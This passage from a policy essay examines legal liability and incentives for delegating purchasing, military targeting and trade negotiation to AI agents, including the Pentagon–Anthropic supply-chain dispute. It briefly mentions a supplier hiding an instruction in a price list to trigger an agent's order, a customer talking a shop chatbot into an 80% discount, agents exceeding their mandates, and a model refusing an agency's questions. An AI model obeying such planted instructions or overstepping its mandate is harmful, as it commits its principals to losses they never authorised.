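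These promises rule out supervised and unsupervised action in the decision to launch. They permit advice and probably approval, in which a machine prepares a strike and a leader accepts it. A leader with two minutes and a single AI-written assessment would still be making the decision. Governments could strengthen these promises by guaranteeing that the leader also hears from someone who has examined the warning data without seeing the AI's conclusion.

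## Who is bound and who is answerable

When an agent's error gets past the hard limits and the reviewers, the organisation may have to honour what the agent did or pay for the damage, and one of its people may be punished. Contract law, the law of war and treaty law treat such errors very differently.

### An order above the limit

The supermarket chain's agent may spend up to $5,000 per order. Suppose somebody forgot to enter that limit in the purchasing system, and the agent orders 50,000 boxes at $0.93 each, for $46,500. The supplier has never seen the agent's mandate and ships the boxes, so the chain will almost certainly have to pay.

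The company would also have to pay if a junior buyer had placed the order. A company that lets a buyer order boxes every week leads suppliers to believe that the buyer is allowed to, which lawyers call apparent authority. Software is not a person and so cannot be a legal agent, but the result is usually the same. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) recounts an illustration from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. An owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop, which bills the owner. When the dog starts making trips that nobody asked for, the owner still has to pay. By the same reasoning, the user whose agent paid $900 for a phone on a $500 budget would probably owe the money.

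In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two companies' software to form a contract. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the act. West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did. A federal law also protects such contracts, as long as the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

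The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, has a rule for deciding whose action it was. Under the text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), any procedure the two companies have agreed on applies first. If there is none, the action belongs to whoever used the system for that purpose. A court would consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, all of which point to the chain. The chain cannot disown the order merely because it did not expect it. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but this one shows what many governments regard as a sensible rule.

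In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The chatbot had told a traveller to claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and awarded the traveller 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false information. The case suggests that a company can owe money for what its chatbot says even if the chatbot has made no contract, though it doesn't show that a chatbot can make one. If the chain's agent wrongly told a box maker that a large order was certain, and the box maker bought cardboard to fill it, the chain might have to cover the loss.

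A German appeal court reached a similar result in 2026 in a case about a chatbot that gave a clinic's doctors false specialist titles on the clinic's behalf. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party but allowed a further appeal.

A Chinese court, by contrast, held that a chatbot's promise was not a binding offer because AI cannot express intent in the legal sense. The chatbot had promised a user 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, which it was, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*. This was a first-instance ruling about a chatbot that nobody had set up to make deals. A purchasing agent would probably be treated differently, because China's E-Commerce Law binds businesses that use automated systems to conclude contracts.

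In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled on shopping agents for the first time. Amazon had accused Perplexity, whose browser has an AI assistant that shops for users, of breaking a law against unauthorised access to computers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the court concluded users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to the digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case. The ruling survived a further challenge in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, but it is preliminary and does not concern contracts. Still, a company that sends an agent to a supplier's website should read the site's terms, because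 the company may be the one that breaks them.

### When mistake is a defence

A company can sometimes escape a contract it made by mistake, but usually only if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. The best-known case on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, it failed to update some of its systems, which then closed customers' positions and placed orders to buy ether at the best available price. Almost the only offers left came from a trading firm, B2C2, whose program asked for about 10 bitcoin per ether whenever the market was nearly empty. That was around 250 times the normal rate, according to Asia Law Network. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

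B2C2 won, partly because Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible. The majority also rejected the defence of mistake. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange was working properly, but they were not mistaken about a term of the contract, since both programs had traded as designed. B2C2 also lacked the knowledge of a mistake that the defence required. Because the programs always gave the same output for the same input, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. They would have wanted evidence that the programmer expected only mistaken buyers to accept such a price and set out to exploit them.

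Lord Mance dissented. As *Algorithmic Contracts* explains, he would have set the contracts aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone badly wrong. His test suits AI agents better than one that looks only at the programmer's state of mind. An agent built on a language model can place different orders in identical runs, and no programmer chose any of them, so the programmer's thinking would explain little about why the agent made a particular deal.

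American law is somewhat more lenient toward the mistaken party. It can let a company out of a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, the other side had reason to know of it, and the company had not taken on the risk. A company that knowingly let an agent buy without checking its work could find the last condition hard to meet.

The UNCITRAL model law includes an optional article on unexpected actions. Under this article, the supplier could not rely on the agent's order if the chain could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it. As more companies report agents that exceed their instructions, the chain will find it harder to argue that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to do so.

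The table applies these rules to different errors in the box order. The answers are estimates, since courts have decided few such cases.

| What went wrong | Does the order bind the chain? |
|---|---|
| The order exceeded the agent's limit, which the supplier did not know | Almost certainly |
| The order exceeded a limit that the chain had told the supplier about | Probably not |
| The agent offered $9.30 a box instead of $0.93, and the supplier's clerk noticed | Probably not |
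| The agent offered $9.30, and the supplier's software accepted without anyone looking | Unclear: the *Quoine* majority's reasoning favours the supplier, and the dissent favours the chain |
| The supplier hid an instruction in its price list that made the agent place the order | Probably not |

The chain can move from the first row to the second by writing to its suppliers. It can also agree with them in advance that any order above $5,000 needs a buyer's signature, or that either side may cancel within a day. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for such deals, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

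A party that tricks an AI agent into a deal should have a weaker claim to hold the other side to it. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a case, reported in a social media post, in which a customer spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to grant an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the shop cancelled. Someone who has worked on a chatbot for an hour can hardly claim to believe that the shop meant to offer that price.

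Under the Uniform Act, a person who mistypes an order to a company's software can withdraw it if the software offered no chance to correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, return any goods and not have benefited from them. The supply chain's agent should therefore repeat the terms and ask for confirmation before it accepts a supplier's offer.

### Recovering the loss from the vendor

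After paying the supplier, the chain may have a claim against the company that sold it the agent. The UNCITRAL model law leaves such claims to other law and to the contract between the two, which often favours the vendor. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance-industry report that standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. This evidence is second-hand, from a personal blog, so a buyer should check its own contract. If the chain paid $3,000 a month and a faulty agent cost it $150,000, a 12-month cap would limit its claim to $36,000, even if the vendor were entirely to blame.

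The vendor would also point out that the chain never set the spending cap. A fair contract gives each side the risks it can control. The vendor might cover losses from an unannounced model change or a failure of its own limits, while the chain covers losses from its instructions and settings. The chain should ask for a higher cap on the vendor's liability, advance notice of model changes, and a right to the logs. Without the logs, it may be unable to prove who was at fault for an error.

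### A plan that leads to an unlawful strike

Suppose a planning agent lists a building as an ammunition store based on a three-year-old report. The building has since become a school. An officer approves the target after a minute, and aircraft destroy it.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible. They must call off or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, or if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

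This duty binds people, so the officer cannot pass it to the agent. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. If the staff had an hour and a recent photograph of the playground, a one-minute approval probably broke the rule, but if rockets seemed about to launch from the building, the staff may have had only a minute to decide.

An officer can break the duty without committing a war crime, because the most relevant crime requires attacking civilians wilfully or intentionally. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case (2003) that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. The general rule on intent in the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, is usually read more strictly. An officer who honestly believed the agent's label may therefore face military discipline but no war crimes charge.

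Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The knowledge requirement varies. Protocol I covers commanders who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a crime was happening, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia declined to punish commanders merely for failing to find out. The Rome Statute uses a broader "should have known" test for military commanders.

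Command responsibility is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and if the officer made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to be responsible for. The case would be different if tests had shown that 5% of the agent's targets relied on outdated reports, the commander had read the results, and the staff had recklessly kept approving targets without checking the reports' dates. The staff might then have committed crimes that the commander had reason to know about.

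A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and owes full reparation for a breach. The officer's failure to check the building would count as the state's failure. But the state is responsible only if there was a breach, and many lawyers would say there was none if the staff took every feasible precaution and still hit a school.

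Victims have few ways to enforce a claim. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The case ended in 1996 with a settlement that included $61.8 million for the families, but the United States did not accept legal liability.

### A clause that an agent accepts

Suppose the trade ministry has let an agent exchange drafts with the neighbour. The neighbour proposes a clause that lets either country block imports "when it considers this necessary", and the agent replies "we accept".

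An AI agent's reply in a trade negotiation does not bind the country it represents. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state normally gives its consent through a person who holds *full powers*, a document naming that person as its representative. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers need no such document. An agent is not a person, so it cannot hold full powers. Under the convention, an unauthorised person's act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, and the same should apply to an act by software.

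A country can confirm an agent's reply by its conduct. If the minister publicly relied on the clause or customs officers began to apply it, the neighbour could argue that the country had adopted the reply. The ministry should withdraw the reply in writing as soon as it notices.

The larger danger is that the clause stays in the draft and an authorised minister signs the final text without noticing it. The signature is still valid, even if the cabinet had forbidden such a clause. A state can rely on a restriction on its representative's authority only if it told the other side beforehand, much as the chain needs to tell suppliers about its $5,000 limit.

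Error is a weak defence, because a state can invoke it only for a fact or situation that it assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. Misjudging what a clause allows would rarely qualify. A state also loses this defence if it contributed to the error or had enough warning to notice it. In the Temple of Preah Vihear case (1962), Thailand argued that a map placing the temple in Cambodia was wrong, but the International Court of Justice held that Thai officials had seen the map and accepted it for years. A ministry that had the agent's draft for three months and never read it would be in a similar position. If both governments agree that the text contains a slip, such as a wrong product code, they can correct it.

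Fraud is a stronger defence. A state may withdraw its consent if another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct led it to conclude the treaty. Hiding an instruction in a document so that the ministry's agent misreports a clause looks like fraud, though the ministry would have to prove who hid the instruction and that the deception led it to sign.

If a treaty requires ratification, a country that has only signed it is not yet bound by its obligations, though it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Lawyers and legislators can reread the text before ratification, which gives the country a last chance to catch an unwanted clause.

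Some agreements bind on signature, with no later check, and they need not look like treaties. In 1990, the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to make a binding agreement, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes were one. A minister who signs an agent's summary of a meeting could make the same mistake, so every such summary should state that it creates no obligations.

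### The responsibility-gap argument

These rules usually identify someone who must pay or honour a deal. They do not always identify someone who deserves blame, and some philosophers think that for certain machines nobody does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it.
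2. A machine that learns can change its behaviour after its makers and operators have finished setting it up.
3. So neither its makers nor its operators can predict or control some of its actions.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Most of today's agents do not retrain themselves while they work, but their behaviour is still unpredictable enough for the third step to hold.

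Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argues that killing in war is acceptable only if someone can justly answer for the deaths. It is unfair to blame the programmer if they warned that the weapon might choose badly, or the commander if their orders did not determine whom it attacked. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. The argument applies less directly to a planning agent, because an officer still picks the target, but much of it still holds if the officer has no real chance to check the agent's work.

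One reply rejects the first premise. People can be responsible for deciding to deploy a machine without foreseeing exactly what it will do. A driver who knows the brakes are failing is to blame for a crash even without knowing whom the car will hit. A commander who uses an agent known to rely on old reports is likewise responsible for the risk. This reply works well for reckless deployment, but less well if the agent passed every reasonable test, because then the commander did nothing wrong. Some would call the destroyed school a tragic accident in that case, but Sparrow could answer that someone should be responsible for choosing to destroy it.

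Another reply is that several people share the responsibility. The vendor trained the model, an official accepted the test results, a commander deployed it and an officer approved the target. Each can blame the others until nobody bears much blame. But each can be fully responsible, just as two people who carelessly start the same fire can each be fully to blame. Courts in many countries can make either one pay for all the damage. An organisation can prevent most of the blame-shifting by giving each person a specific duty beforehand, such as checking the age of every report used to select a target.

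Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) extends this to software, including AI, in products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers people who suffer injury or damage to private property from a defective product, so it would not help the supermarket chain with its unwanted boxes. Strict liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to prevent harm. But it does not establish who did wrong, and criminal courts cannot use it to convict a commander of a war crime.

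California has taken a narrower approach. DLA Piper reports that a 2025 law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable, and they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

The accountability gap is therefore narrower than the argument implies. Someone nearly always has to bear the loss under a contract, and a person with authority has to consent to a treaty. The gap is most serious in war, where honest mistakes went unpunished even before anyone used AI. Agents could widen it by giving more people a reasonable excuse for believing something false. If an army makes officers approve targets too quickly to check them, it creates much of that excuse itself, and whoever set the pace should be held responsible.

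### Records that make blame possible to assign

Disputes will be hard to resolve if nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR, raises this problem. An ordinary activity log provides only part of the explanation. Investigators also need to know what people knew and what they had a chance to check.

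| What investigators need to establish | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Who chose to use the agent for this task | A signed decision to deploy it, with the mandate and the names of those responsible |
| What the other side knew | Notices of the agent's limits, and every message exchanged |
| Whether anyone had a warning | Test results and error reports, with dates and the names of those who received them |
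| Whether the reviewer could have caught the error | What the screen showed, which sources the reviewer opened, and how long the review took |
| Whether the vendor changed something | Model version, settings and notices of updates |
| Who could commit the state | Full powers, and a note of who cleared each draft before it went out |

Investigators cannot replace these records by rerunning the agent, because its answers vary. UNCITRAL's guide warns that details of a third-party system's design and operation may be unavailable, which is another reason to secure access in the vendor's contract.

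Good records can also be used against the people who keep them. A test report in a commander's inbox may be evidence that the commander knew about a fault, so an ambitious commander might prefer not to receive it. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore order the tests, deliver the results and keep a copy. In a company, that could be the internal auditor.

The records also have to outlast the agent. A supplier may sue within a year or two, but a dispute over a treaty clause can begin a decade after signature, when the officials who approved the draft have retired.

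## What pushes delegation forward and what holds it back

Retailers, armed forces and trade ministries have different reasons to delegate decisions to AI agents and different reasons not to. Labour costs matter a great deal to a retail chain that places 10,000 orders a week, but hardly at all to a ministry that signs a trade agreement every few years. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each reason is in each job.

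| Force | Direction | Supply chains | Military planning | Trade negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | For | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Too few skilled staff | For | Moderate | Moderate | Strong in small states |
| Rising ability | For | Strong | Strong for drafting | Strong for reading and drafting |
| Faster rivals | For | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Poor data | Against | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
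| Pilots that never spread | Against | Strong | Moderate | Too few pilots to tell |
| Liability | Against | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Loss of bargaining relationships | Against | Moderate | Weak | Strong |
| Political legitimacy | Against | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Dependence on a few model suppliers | Against | Moderate | Strong | Strong |

### Cost and staff

Running a model costs little compared with a buyer's time. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, both 20% lower than for the previous version. An agent that read 5,000 tokens and wrote 500 to place a reorder would cost 6 cents. The supermarket chain's 10,000 weekly orders would therefore cost $600, compared with $20,000 for buyers' time at $2 an order. The larger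 expenses are connecting the agent to the company's records, testing it and reviewing its work.

Many supply chain managers expect AI agents to reduce staffing. Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to companies and their software suppliers, surveyed 509 supply chain leaders between July and October 2025. It found that 55% expected agents to reduce the need for entry-level hiring, and 51% expected cuts to the overall workforce. Few can have based their answers on their own results, because Gartner estimates that only 5% of companies with supply chain software were using agent features that year.

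Wages have much less influence on whether military planning and trade negotiation are delegated. A slightly worse trade deal could easily cost a country more than it pays its whole negotiating team. A shortage of people is a better reason for a ministry to use agents, especially when a team of three negotiators has thousands of pages to read. But the same shortage leaves nobody to check the agent's work, so it is a much stronger reason to let agents advise than to let them act under supervision. Companies that stop hiring junior buyers may create this problem for themselves, because in ten years they will have fewer experienced buyers who can spot a wrong order at a glance.

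### Rising ability

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest measure of how fast agents have improved at paid work. It contains 240 freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the files and the work a professional delivered. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

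The index measures little of what makes the three jobs hard. Many of its projects are video, design or 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires dealing with a client, working in a team, or waiting to find out whether the result was good, all of which buyers, planners and negotiators do. No one in the test tries to mislead the agent. But the index may understate agents' ability in trade work. It excludes most writing jobs because models could already do many of them, and trade officials spend much of their time reading and drafting.

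The time taken to check the work matters as much as the success rate. The professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project, while evaluators judged an agent's version in 11.4 minutes on average. If checking is that quick, an agent can be worth using even though it fails more often than it succeeds. But the evaluators could compare the agent's version with the professional's finished work, whereas an officer judging a plan to capture a bridge has no correct plan to compare it with. As agents improve, drafting therefore moves to them in all three jobs, but the improvement supports looser degrees of delegation mainly in stock ordering and freight, where results arrive quickly.

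### Rivalry over speed

Competition can make organisations delegate more than any of them would like. Suppose two supermarket chains compete for goods whenever a supplier runs short. If only one chain drops human approval, its agent buys first and takes $50,000 of profit from the other. Dropping approval also costs a chain $20,000 in mistakes. Each chain is therefore better off dropping approval whatever the other does, but if both drop it, neither gains an advantage and each is $20,000 worse off than if both had kept it.

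| | First chain | Second chain |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep approval | $0 | $0 |
| Only the first drops it | +$30,000 | −$50,000 |
| Both drop it | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |

Each chain does better by dropping approval, whatever the other does. If its rival keeps approval, a chain that drops it gains $30,000 instead of nothing. If its rival drops approval, a chain that also drops it loses $20,000 instead of $50,000. So both drop approval, and both end up worse off than if they had both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

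Armies may face the same problem with higher stakes. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies might one day have to field weapons that need no human operator if their enemies do so first. Similarly, AI companies' executives increasingly see their own competition as a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The executives' view shows how competitors experience such a race, but not how much an army gains by deciding faster.

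The usual reply is that deciding faster doesn't help if the decision is bad. If mistakes cost each chain $60,000 instead of $20,000, a chain that dropped approval while the other kept it would lose $10,000, so neither would have a reason to do it. In this example, the trap exists only while mistakes cost less than the faster side gains. For military planning, nobody has published good figures for either the harm from mistakes or the benefit of speed. The Air Force's DASH trials measured how quickly software produced valid plans, but not how much a quicker plan helps in battle.

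Speed also helps only when the decision is the bottleneck. A brigade that plans in two hours instead of five gains nothing if it must wait until midnight for its boats. A ship under missile attack, by contrast, may have only seconds to respond. The rivalry argument is therefore strong for missile defence, much weaker for a campaign plan, and weaker still for trade talks, where the other government has to study each offer and its parliament may take months to ratify the result.

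However, the reply that a fast bad decision is no advantage is good advice to a commander but poorly predicts what frightened commanders will do. It assumes that leaders take into account all the harm their mistakes cause, when much of that harm falls on civilians and other countries. Leaders may also wrongly believe that an enemy has already removed human approval, since outsiders cannot see its software settings.

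### Forecasts and actual use

In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that spending on supply chain software with agent features would nearly double every year, from under $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030. Among companies with such software, it expects the share using these features to rise from 5% to 60%. The spending figure includes AI assistants and simple agents, so much of the money may go to software that decides very little. Gartner also expects companies to deploy agents more slowly than vendors offer them, because the companies' data, working methods and staff are not ready.

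In a separate forecast, Gartner (2026) predicts that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031. Even then, people could still handle nearly everything important. If 60 out of 100 disruptions are late trucks that cost $500 each and the other 40 cost $20,000 each, agents that handle only the late trucks would resolve 60% of the disruptions but less than 4% of the losses. For now, Gartner recommends full automation only for low-risk decisions, because the technology is immature and companies lack the necessary data. This caution is more credible than the percentages it forecasts, since Gartner earns money from companies that want help adopting AI and has less to gain from telling them to wait.

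State of AI's *The $53 Billion Signal* cites a 2026 survey of 500 supply chain professionals by Deloitte and the industry group MHI, which put AI adoption at 41%, up from 30% the year before. "AI" is a much broader category than agents. Gartner's 5% comes from a different group and an earlier year, but the gap suggests that most companies that use AI have not let it make decisions. Gartner (2025) predicted that half of all software products covering several supply chain functions would use agents to carry out decisions by 2030, though customers can buy such a product and leave the agents switched off.

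Poor data helps explain why pilots fail to spread. A company with 20 warehouses will naturally try an agent first in the best-run one. If the other 19 use different product codes or count their stock once a month, the company has to fix each one's records before the agent can work there. Armed forces have the same difficulty with classified networks that do not connect to each other. Trade ministries have an easier start because treaties and tariffs are public, but the most valuable fact, how much parliament would accept, is not in any database.

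Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers AI in general. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. It asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

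These dates may be too late. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% reliability by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured that reliability on tasks that take 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel also answered before Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index. But even a system that met the institute's definition would have no authority to commit an army or sign a treaty.

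### Liability and relationships

Liability slows delegation most where one mistake can do serious damage. A company that has to honour its agent's orders has good reason to require a person's signature on large purchases, but much less reason to require one for small, routine orders. Officers who might have to answer for a strike will want to see the evidence before approving it. Trade ministries worry more about leaks and bad terms than about lawsuits.

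An organisation that hands negotiations to agents can also lose its relationships with the other side. A box maker that runs short may first supply the buyer who paid early during its last crisis. If agents have handled every conversation since then, neither company may know whom to call. This matters for a few important suppliers, but not for the hundreds of small ones that never had a personal contact. It matters in all trade negotiations, because negotiators often learn what the other side's parliament would approve through remarks that nobody would put in writing.

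### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An organisation that uses agents also depends on whoever supplies the model. The main example is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused.

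President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had previously used this label only for foreign adversaries. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Removing them was not easy, and weeks later The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was still using it in the bombing of Iran.

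Two courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also considered the Pentagon free to choose its AI vendor. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges required only a reasonable concern about risk, not hostile intent. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms.

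According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

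On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings before.

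The Pentagon had a real problem, whatever the courts decide about its response. A supplier can train limits into a model, and a military staff may not discover them until the model refuses a task during an operation. But the supplier's terms were also one of the few outside checks on unsupervised weapons, and a government can escape that check by switching suppliers. A staff that relies on agents should test them on the tasks it may need well before an operation, and keep a second supplier's model ready. A retailer can switch more easily, because many models can reorder stock. A small country's trade ministry may have the least choice, since its supplier is probably foreign and would lose little by dropping it as a customer.

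### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about how much decision-making people should ever give up. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency.

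Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. In his reply, printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguishes governing a society from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. He objects to government by AI on the same grounds as autocracy. He argues that people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if AI made better decisions. He takes a mixed view of automating tasks, and accuses some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism. All these companies sell AI that automates work, so each has a commercial interest in how the public sees the question.

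Under Amodei's distinction, ordering stock is clearly a task, while deciding to go to war or open a market to imports is clearly government. Most of the work in military planning and trade falls between the two. Matching product codes is a task, but an agent is making policy if it drafts every tariff offer for a minister who never reads them. The comparison with self-driving cars fails for wars and treaties, which are too rare to produce statistics like those on car crashes.

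On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that governments agree to a "Manchester Compact" under which humans would always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims as control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use for the public good. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees no reliable evidence that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems.

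Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, but American support is doubtful. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that in September, Trump dismissed the need for any guardrail except a strong and smart president.

The proposed compact is mainly about AI systems that build their successors, and it may change little in supply chains, military planning or trade negotiation. It calls for people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Supervised action already meets that requirement, so a government could sign the compact and still let agents order ammunition or exchange tariff offers without approval.
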